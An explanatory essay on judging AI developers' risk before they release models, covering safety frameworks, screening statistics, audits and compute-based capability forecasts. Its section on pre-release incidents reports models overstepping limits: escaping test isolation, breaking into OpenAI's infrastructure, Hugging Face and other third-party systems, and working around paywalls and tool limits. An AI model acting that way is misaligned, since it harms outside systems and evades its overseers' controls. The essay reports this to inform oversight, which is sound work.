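# Judging the risk of an AI developer before it releases anything

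## What can be known about an AI developer that has no product

Some companies that train AI models have money, chips and researchers for years before they have anything an outsider can test. One is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded with two colleagues in June 2024. It has since raised about $8 billion and hired roughly 50 people. By the autumn of 2026 it had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*.

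Leonis Capital, a venture capital firm, counts 119 start-ups that, like SSI, put research first and products later. Investors have given them $94.3 billion since 2024, though most have no revenue and some have no product. According to the firm's analysis, which appears in Chinese translation as 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), investors value such a company by who founded it, who has agreed to join and how many other investors want a share.

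Investors already judge AI developers before any results exist, to estimate whether they will get their money back. A regulator or an insurer might use much the same facts to judge danger. The United States has for years made similar judgments in other fields, reviewing certain experiments on dangerous pathogens before funding them and certain foreign investments before allowing them to proceed.

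### Inputs and outputs

A developer is the company or other organisation that trains an AI model. One developer may train many models and release only some of them. An input is something an observer can see about a developer before it has results: its computing power, money, staff, stated aims and governance. An output is a trained model, a product or a result that somebody can test directly.

A model produces outputs before it is released. The developer's staff can question and measure it once training ends, and to some extent during training, but everyone else still has only inputs to go on. Judging a developer before any model exists is therefore harder than testing a finished model that is not yet on sale, although both happen "before release".

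Outsiders discuss computing power more than any other input, usually in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. During training, the developer feeds the model data and gradually adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, and each adjustment takes a countable number of multiplications and additions. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the developer achieves, times the length of the run in seconds. In an invented example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, working at 40% of full speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who has read about a chip contract knows at most the number of chips and their full speed.

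A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for what it will do when its models reach given levels of danger. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include a promise to halt development if a worrying ability appears before protections are ready, and a timetable for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

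OpenAI keeps a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties, and that one does depend on compute thresholds written into law. Both documents count as inputs because anyone can read them without access to a model, but reading them doesn't show whether the company follows them.

### Dangerous capability and unsafe practice

People who ask whether a developer is dangerous may be worried about dangerous capabilities or unsafe practices. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. An unsafe practice is conduct by the developer that raises risk whatever its models can do, such as poor security or breaking a safety commitment.

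A developer can rate high on dangerous capability and low on unsafe practice, or the reverse. The first kind might have a model that is an expert at breaking into computers, but train it on isolated machines, guard the weights closely and let outside testers in early. The second might be a small developer with a mediocre model, unlocked servers and a safety policy that it dropped without telling anyone. Its model can do little harm, at least until it can afford a better one.

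Real developers are harder to sort. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was its first to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI identified this dangerous capability before release and said that stronger safeguards were necessary, which is roughly what one would hope for. But it has also had trouble containing its models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes an internal cybersecurity test in which its models got past the controls isolating them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to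 target Hugging Face.

An observer needs different evidence for each worry. A large stock of chips may well indicate what a developer's models will be able to do, but it is a much poorer guide to whether the staff will check that a test machine is really offline.

### Why release is a late moment to start looking

A model is a file of weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model, whether or not the developer has put it on sale. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also introduced a stricter security standard to make its model weights harder to steal. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude 4 You* that a developer that might soon need such measures needs them now. By the same reasoning, the weights needed protection before the launch, because they already existed.

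Models can also cause trouble while their developers are still training and testing them, as happened several times in 2026. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's current rules. Frontier training runs have no live internet connection, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) also reported. An outsider following OpenAI's funding, hiring and chip contracts that September could not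 have foreseen the problem.

The second case is a collection of smaller failures. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, the company grouped them into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.
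- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

This evidence is only partly about models before release, because one of the cases involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already on the market. The word "minimal" is also Anthropic's own, and outsiders can check little because the company did not name the organisations involved. It withheld the names partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which is reasonable.

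Anthropic considers those failures much less serious than four others, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. It disclosed three of them in July. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), they occurred in cybersecurity tests before deployment and involved models including Mythos 5 and an internal research model. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, while Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access.

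The fourth incident is the most informative for judging a developer from outside. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into somebody else's computer, and Anthropic found this only in August. The company's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider search, through roughly 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and no others as bad. That is reassuring about the number of incidents, but Anthropic still took about seven months to notice the break-in, even with full access to its own records.

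In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model still in development had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the setup, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

A developer may also use a model internally without releasing it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and a limited group of staff used it under monitoring. That July, OpenAI reported that they had seen unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not caught. It had paused access, written new tests based on what had happened, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. This was probably a success for careful internal use, but OpenAI had been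 using the tests that missed the behaviour to decide whether a model was ready to deploy, and staff found the gap only by using the model for real work.

OpenAI has since argued for an earlier checkpoint. On 28 September 2026, during its own pause, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for good results. It would like these documents to become full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use, but it admits that AI developers are some way from that standard.

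### Who can see what, and when

Four stages matter before release: the founding of the company, its first large compute contract, the start of training, and internal use. At founding, the public mostly learns names and intentions. When SSI began, Fortune (2024) reported its founders, its aim and its two locations, Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Eight months later, with a $30 billion valuation under discussion, Fortune (2025) reported that little was known beyond the aim.

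Outside estimates differ even on basic facts such as staff and funding. FutureSearch estimates that SSI has roughly 50 staff, while LinkedIn showed 33 people in July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Its funding is even less clear. FutureSearch adds up three rounds to reach $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. The data company PitchBook puts the figure at $7 billion, which SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives as the total so far and 智东西 gives as the total before Nvidia's investment. If 智东西 is right, SSI has raised about $12 billion, 50% more than FutureSearch's total.

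Investors and suppliers see more than the public does. Nvidia, which is both to SSI, stated that it entered the partnership after "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research (NVIDIA, 2026), but it did not publish what it saw. Its enthusiasm is some evidence that the research is promising, though Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use. Nvidia did not claim to have examined SSI's safety practices.

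The table shows the stage at which each group can normally first see each input. It is based partly on the cases above and partly on how each group usually deals with a developer, so individual companies will differ from it. The last row covers conduct that begins only once the developer has a model to handle.

| What there is to see | Public | Investors | Cloud providers and chip suppliers | Employees | Governments |
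|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Founding | Founding, often with research plans | Founding | Founding | Founding |
| Money | Founding, if the developer announces it | Founding | First large compute contract | Founding, in outline | Same as the public |
| Staff | Founders at founding, others piecemeal | Founding | Little at any stage | Founding | Same as the public |
| Compute | First large contract, if either side announces it | First large contract | First large contract, then actual usage once training starts | First large contract, then details of the run once training starts | Same as the public, unless a law or agreement provides more |
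| Safety framework and governance | On publication, at any stage | Founding, if they ask | Rarely | Founding, including how the rules work in practice | On publication, or earlier under a law or agreement |
| Handling of models in training and internal use | Only if the developer discloses it | Only if the developer tells them | Rarely | Start of training | When the developer briefs them or a law requires it |

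Outsiders are more likely to miss the start of training than any other stage. The two parties to a compute contract often issue a press release because both want the publicity, but the developer does not have to announce a training run. The cloud provider can see that thousands of chips have become busy, but it will not normally know what model they are training or how it behaves.

Employees know the most about a developer's work, but confidentiality usually limits what they can tell others. OpenAI has begun to let some outsiders see part of what its employees see. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four groups that will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include a secure environment on site, discussions with employees and rules for publishing what the assessors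 find. The groups have this access because OpenAI agreed to it, and a secretive start-up could refuse.

Governments have so far tended to get involved late. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that there was time to assess its capabilities before the public launch on 9 July. That gave officials a model to test, which is far more informative than a hiring list or a chip contract. But OpenAI had already trained the model by then, and anything that went wrong during training or internal use had already happened. Some laws now require developers to report earlier.

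## How to tell whether a judgment of risk was right

A government that reviews AI developers before they have a model to test must judge them by their inputs, and it will sometimes misjudge them. The value of early review depends on how often the government overestimates risk and how often it underestimates it. Much of the vocabulary for counting such errors comes from medicine, where doctors often use a cheap, imperfect test to decide who needs an expensive one.

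### Misses and false alarms

Imagine a reviewer who sorts developers into a flagged group and a cleared group. A miss is a harmful developer that the reviewer cleared, and a false alarm is a harmless one that the reviewer flagged. Four proportions matter:

- Sensitivity is the share of harmful developers that the reviewer flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless developers that the reviewer clears.
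- The base rate is the share of all developers that are harmful.
- Precision is the share of flagged developers that really are harmful. Medical writers call it positive predictive value.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test for prostate cancer that divides the level of a protein in the blood by the size of the prostate. It uses the records of 2,162 men who had a biopsy for suspected cancer. At the chosen cutoff, the test flagged 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without significant cancer, a specificity of only 16%. As a result, only 26% of the men it flagged had significant cancer, which is the test's precision.

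Nearly doubling the cutoff raised specificity to 57% and lowered sensitivity to 72%. At those rates, nearly 700 more men would have avoided a needless biopsy, and the test would have missed about 130 more cancers. A reviewer of AI developers makes the same trade-off when deciding how large a chip contract or how weak a safety framework should count as a warning.

### Forty developers and four hundred

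Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the quality of the screen:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all developers that are harmful and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless and flagged.

A hypothetical screen catches 75% of harmful developers and clears 90% of harmless ones. The table shows its results for a group of 40 developers and a group of 400, each with 4 harmful members. Some counts are fractions because they are averages over many imagined rounds.

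| Developers screened | Harmful | Base rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 10% | 3 | 3.6 | about 45% |
| 400 | 4 | 1% | 3 | 39.6 | about 7% |

A regulator that screened every start-up would flag about 13 harmless companies for each harmful one, compared with just over one if it screened only the short list.

The comparison favors the short list, but it assumes that the list includes all four harmful developers. Suppose the cut from 400 to 40 leaves out two of them, perhaps because they seemed too small to matter. The screen then flags, on average, 1.5 of the remaining two and 3.8 of the 38 harmless developers. Precision drops to 28%, and the regulator catches an average of 1.5 of the original four. The screen may also do worse on a short list than on the whole field, since harmless companies get onto the list by resembling harmful ones.

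The share of judgments that were correct is a poor measure when harm is rare. An official who cleared all 400 developers without reading any files would be right 99% of the time, while the hypothetical screen, which finds three of the four harmful developers, would be right only about 90% of the time.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council worked through the same problem for screening government staff. It imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a lie detector more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. If the test is set to catch 80% of the spies, 1,606 people fail, 8 of them spies. If the test requires stronger evidence to fail someone, only 41 people fail and more than 99.5% of employees are classified correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

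The Council concluded that agencies that use the test at all should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. That seems right for AI developers too. A precision of 7% may be acceptable if a flag leads to a few days of questions, but it is hard to defend if a flag leads to a ban.

If the regulator put the 42.6 flagged developers from the larger group through a second check of the same quality, about 2.3 harmful and 4 harmless ones would fail it. Precision would rise from 7% to about 36%, but the two checks together would catch only 56% of harmful developers, down from 75%. These figures assume that the checks make unrelated mistakes. If both relied on chip contracts and hiring lists, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and precision would rise less. The Council saw good theoretical reasons for screening in stages but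 found no serious study of it in security work.

It also raised concerns about deliberate evasion, because the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to learn how to pass. A developer can learn to write a reassuring safety framework.

### Why reviewers seldom know how often they are right

These calculations all assume that someone knows which developers were harmful. In a real review system nobody does, partly because the review changes what happens.

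D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing the difficulty when he was a student consultant to a small-loans company. Loan officers decided who could borrow, and the company recorded who repaid. He wanted to know whether an algorithm would decide better. He could look up whether borrowers the algorithm would have refused had defaulted, but applicants it would have accepted and the officers had refused had no repayment records, because they never received loans.

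*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this problem and gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant.

A regulator that blocks a developer, like a loan officer who rejects an applicant, can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose it reviews 400 developers, blocks 43 and clears 357, and years later one of the cleared developers has caused serious harm. The regulator's records would be the same whether all 43 blocked developers would have been harmless or all 43 would have been harmful. Its precision and sensitivity were both zero in the first case, but 100% and 98% in the second.

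Approving a project with conditions provides only a little evidence about whether the judgment of risk was right. If nothing goes wrong, the conditions may have prevented harm or may have been unnecessary. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign deals for national security risk, publishes counts of its cases, but those counts don't show how many of its interventions were needed.

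Failing to flag a harmful developer is also easier to notice than flagging a safe one. The harm may be reported in the newspapers, but a company that was wrongly flagged can only insist that it would have behaved well, which a harmful company would say too. Officials who expect blame mainly for visible mistakes therefore have some reason to flag too many companies, although pressure from industry can push them the other way.

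Doctors usually have the reverse problem, known as verification bias. They give a definitive test only to patients who fail a cheap one, so they rarely find out about the cancers the cheap test missed. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, checking only the flagged patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Statisticians have ways to correct for this, but the simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* found them inadequate when the test misses few cases. A reviewer of AI developers could expect to have very few misses to learn from.

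An AI regulator could easily have both problems. It would block some of the developers it flagged, so it would never learn what they would have done. It would also stop looking closely at the developers it cleared.

Random assignment can supply part of the missing information. D'Amour discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which an organisation randomly assigns cases to two ways of deciding, such as a strict set of rules and a lenient one. From the outcomes it observes, the organisation can calculate which way does less harm through its mistakes, and by how much, even though many individual outcomes stay hidden. To use this method on AI developers, a regulator would have to let some companies proceed that its stricter reviewers would have stopped. A lender can accept a few extra defaults in return for better information, but few governments would take that kind of risk with a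 model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

A reviewer's recent decisions will tend to look better than older ones, because incidents can take time to discover. A reviewer who had cleared Anthropic and checked the result in June 2026 would have counted the case as a success, because the company had not yet discovered its model's break-in that January.

People also disagree about what counts as harmful. The National Research Council found that none of the agencies using lie detectors for security screening had clear and stable criteria for judging the answers. People could disagree just as widely about AI developers. After the Hugging Face break-in, an observer who counts any unauthorised access as harm would class OpenAI as harmful, but one who counts only deaths or very large losses would not.

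In a small group, the definition of "harmful" can decide the result. Suppose a regulator flags 7 of 40 developers. If 2 of the 7 meet a narrow definition and 5 meet a broad one, the regulator's precision is 29% under the narrow definition and 71% under the broad one. The regulator should write down its definition before it sees any outcomes, when nobody knows which one will make the reviewers look more accurate.

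### Auditing the cases that passed

Reviewers can estimate how many cases they wrongly cleared by choosing some cleared cases at random and examining them as closely as flagged ones. The choice has to be random because auditing only the cleared cases that already look worrying would overstate the number of misses, and auditing only volunteers would probably understate it.

Suppose a regulator has cleared 1,000 cases, audits 250 of them and finds that 5 are bad. That is 2% of the sample, so the regulator should expect about 20 bad cases among the 1,000, including the 5 it has found. The sample could be unusually good or bad by chance, so a 95% range for the total runs from about 8 to a little over 40.

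Investigators can then use the estimate of misses to estimate sensitivity. If they confirmed 60 harmful cases among those the regulator had flagged, and it missed roughly 20, it caught 60 of roughly 80, or 75%. This works only if they can determine whether flagged cases were truly harmful, and blocking a project makes that harder.

If the audit finds no bad cases, there may still be some among the other 750. If the true share of bad cases is p, the chance of finding none in 250 independent draws is (1 − p)^250. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/250, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1.2%, or up to about 12 misses in the 1,000 cases.

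The shortcut of dividing three by the sample size is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might think an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. The rule gives a slightly high limit here because the regulator has checked a quarter of the cases and knows those are fine. Allowing for this lowers the limit to about 10. *Missing data as data* makes the general point that finding nothing is stronger evidence when the sample covers most of the population.

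Both calculations assume that the auditors recognise every bad case they examine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. If auditors detect only half of the bad cases they examine, the 5 they found suggest about 40 in all, and the upper bound after an audit that finds none doubles to 2.4%. An auditor of AI developers who read only published safety frameworks would probably detect far fewer than half of the unsafe practices.

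Audits are also much less informative in a small field. The hypothetical screen clears about 33 of the 40 developers on the short list. A regulator could audit all 33, find nothing wrong, and still be unable to rule out a miss rate of about 9% among similar developers in future. Audits are better suited to fields with many routine decisions, and US policy on risky pathogen research added an audit rule in 2026.

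### A test on American workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, with its state partners, visits fewer than 1% of them a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA chose some of its inspections partly by lottery, which produced the sort of evidence that review systems usually lack. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used that lottery to study how well a workplace's record predicts later injuries and whether OSHA was inspecting the right places.

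Each year OSHA collected injury figures from 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. Where a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, software chose at random which workplaces it would visit. Many of the others continued to report their injuries, so the researchers could see what happened at flagged workplaces when the regulator left them alone. When a project is blocked, no one can see what would have happened if it had gone ahead.

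They studied 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010, each representing one workplace on one year's list, and had later injury data for 13,736 of them. They trained a statistical model on a random half of the lottery sample, using only workplaces that the lottery had not selected for inspection. Its inputs included past injuries, hours worked, the industry's injury rate, earlier inspections and complaints, and the age of the business. They then compared the model's predictions with what happened at unselected workplaces in the other half, and repeated this with 250 different random splits.

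The predictions explained 68% of the variation in serious injuries over the year of the listing and the four years after it. When Johnson and colleagues tried the model on listed workplaces outside the lottery sample, the figure was 70%. These are strong results for predicting harm from an organisation's record, but they probably partly reflect size, because the model predicted the number of injuries rather than the rate, and a large factory has more workers who could be hurt. Individual predictions were also rough, with a typical error of 3.8 serious injuries a year, when the average workplace in the comparison group had about 4.6.

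OSHA had been choosing which workplaces to inspect by a single year's injury rate, from two years earlier. The researchers estimated that the same number of inspections would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries if OSHA had inspected the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years. Choosing by the model's predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and choosing by the predicted benefit of an inspection 2.2 times as many. Most of the gain came from using a longer record, which needs no machine learning. One year's figure may reflect a single accident that the employer has already dealt with, whereas four bad years suggest a lasting problem.

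Those multiples depend on how many injuries an inspection prevents, and the evidence on that is weaker. The published study estimates 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a fall of 9%. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports a smaller effect from the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. Injuries fell by 3% at workplaces the lottery selected and 4% at those OSHA inspected, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The U.S. Department of Labor's separate *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* found no statistically significant effects. The evidence for the injury forecasts is stronger because the researchers checked them against injuries at workplaces the lottery had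 not selected.

The injury figures came from the employers themselves, who may have had reason to underreport. OSHA audited a random sample of their reports, found little misreporting, and fined the employers it caught. Johnson and colleagues also looked for a suspicious cluster of workplaces reporting rates just below the cutoff for inspection and found none. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, however, argues that choosing workplaces to inspect by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully with the rules and misses firms that report inaccurately. It argues that this method also misses firms whose dangerous conditions haven't yet hurt anyone badly, which is the problem that would worry an AI regulator most.

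Nobody could repeat this study on AI developers today, because there are far too few of them. Leonis Capital counted 119 research-first start-ups. If as many as 10% of those turned out to be harmful, there would be about 12 cases, and splitting them as Johnson and colleagues did would leave 6 for developing a screen and 6 for testing it. A screen that caught 3 out of 4 harmful developers would have a measured sensitivity of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%. Narrowing that interval to ten percentage points either way would take about 72 harmful developers. That would require roughly 720 developers in total if 10% were harmful, or 7,200 if 1% were.

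Researchers could get a larger sample by counting smaller failures, such as security breaches or missed safety deadlines, and by treating each model or training run as a separate case. But runs by the same company are not independent, and a developer with many small failures may not be the one that causes a catastrophe.

The workplace study also had records of earlier injuries at the same workplace, which supplied many of its predictors. A developer that has yet to train a model has no such record. Even if there were more AI companies to study, a reviewer would have to rely on the equivalents of a business's size, age and industry.

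## Compute contracts and spending as signs of future capability

An AI developer's computing power is its nearest equivalent of a factory's size. Outsiders can often learn something about it months before a model exists, and researchers understand fairly well why it should predict what the model will be able to do.

### Why more compute makes a more capable model

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss is a measure of how wrong those predictions are. Loss falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give the form that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which in simpler notation is:

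L = F + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and F is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers find A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to many training runs. A developer that enlarges only the model soon gains very little, because the data term doesn't shrink, so developers normally increase the training data too.

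Training compute, C, depends on the same two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change the weights. Someone who knows the total training compute (C), and assumes that the developer balances model size and data sensibly, can therefore estimate the loss without knowing the number of weights (N) or training tokens (D).

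It is harder to get from loss to particular abilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes loss as a reasonable guide to practical ability, though models occasionally turn out to have abilities that nobody had predicted. Mertens and colleagues work with the odds of a right answer. If y is a model's score on a test, after a correction for lucky guesses, their main estimate is:

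ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C)

The constant varies with the developer and the release date. Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, which raises a score of 30% to about 49% and a score of 80% to about 90%.

### From a contract to a training run

The invented developer from earlier runs its 10,000 chips at 40% of full speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

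10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Caputo says leading models seem to train on around 15 trillion tokens. For that many tokens, the formula for C implies a model of about 350 billion weights.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 had set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The total in the example is three times the European threshold and less than a third of the American one. But the total depends heavily on how efficiently the chips run and for how long, which a chip contract doesn't reveal. The table gives the total for the same 10,000 chips, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

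| Share of full speed | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

None of these runs comes close to 10^26 operations. Reaching that total at 40% of full speed would take about 10,000 chips running for 290 days, or 32,000 chips running for 90 days.

Even 40% may be too high. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. They assume only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts. The length of a run is just as hard for outsiders to determine. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI attributes a factor of about 1.5 a year to longer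 runs, slightly more than it attributes to faster chips.

Many announcements give a sum of money but not the number of chips. Denain and Wu assume that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00, so $50 million buys 17 to 33 million chip-hours. With their range for pretraining efficiency, that comes to between 0.9 and 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that these prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

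Other announcements give the amount of compute in terms of electric power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100s, or about 900,000 per gigawatt. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with roughly the speed used in the example. A year earlier, the same calculation gave about 640,000 per gigawatt, because OpenAI's chips were older and less efficient.

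How much of a developer's compute will go into the model it eventually releases is the hardest thing to estimate. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models. The final training runs took about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was about 10%. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. The final runs' share of actual FLOP may be somewhat higher, since they use the chips more fully than experiments do.

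Suppose a developer such as SSI, which has raised roughly $8 billion, spent $1 billion on research compute in a year and put 10% to 23% of it into one final run. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, the run would use between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider could be fairly confident that the model would pass the European threshold but could not tell whether it would pass 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips would raise both ends of the range, and splitting the money among several models would lower them.

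People also disagree about what compute a regulator should count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes including discarded training runs and any "teacher" model whose outputs the developer used, but excluding work done purely for safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would exclude the discarded runs. If a developer puts only a tenth of its compute into the final run, counting the discarded runs could raise its official total several-fold.

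### How closely compute tracks measured capability

Mertens and colleagues ran the largest recent test of the link between training compute and capability, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and divided the variation in scores among compute, release date, developer and an unexplained remainder, which they assigned to the individual model. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among 122 models from major developers. The unexplained remainder was 47% and 36%, respectively.

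They found a much stronger link among the best models. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top model early in the period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model at the end.

Those two percentages are less reliable than the rest. They describe two models, and the compute figures for large proprietary models come from one website's estimates. That website puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that GPT-4.5 cost a little under $500 million to train. Even at the lowest price and highest efficiency that Denain and Wu consider, $500 million buys about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the website's estimate.

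Mertens and colleagues estimated that compute explained a rise of 2.9 in the log-odds between the two models, more than the total rise of 2.5. If the lower figure is right and the rest of the estimate is unchanged, compute explains 2.1, which is still most of the rise. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, compute was still the main driver of progress among the top models.

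The spread in efficiency within a single company is a bigger obstacle to forecasting a particular model. After adjusting for developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the efficiency range got as much from their compute as models near the bottom would have got from 41 times more. An outsider who knew the exact FLOP of a coming run would still not know where the model would fall in this range, which is wider than the gap between the smallest and largest figures in the table above.

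*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found a similar pattern on two harder tests. Above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and about 17 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, though the mathematics results were much more scattered. The analysis left out many of the strongest models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside their developers had a compute figure for them. Epoch AI has the same problem with closed models in general, especially recent ones, so researchers have the least information about the models of greatest concern to a regulator.

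One can also compare developers by their total compute. Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute in use at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. In November 2026, the top two models on Epoch AI's index of general capability were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic had one of the top two models despite ranking third in compute at the end of 2025, perhaps partly because its compute was catching up. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

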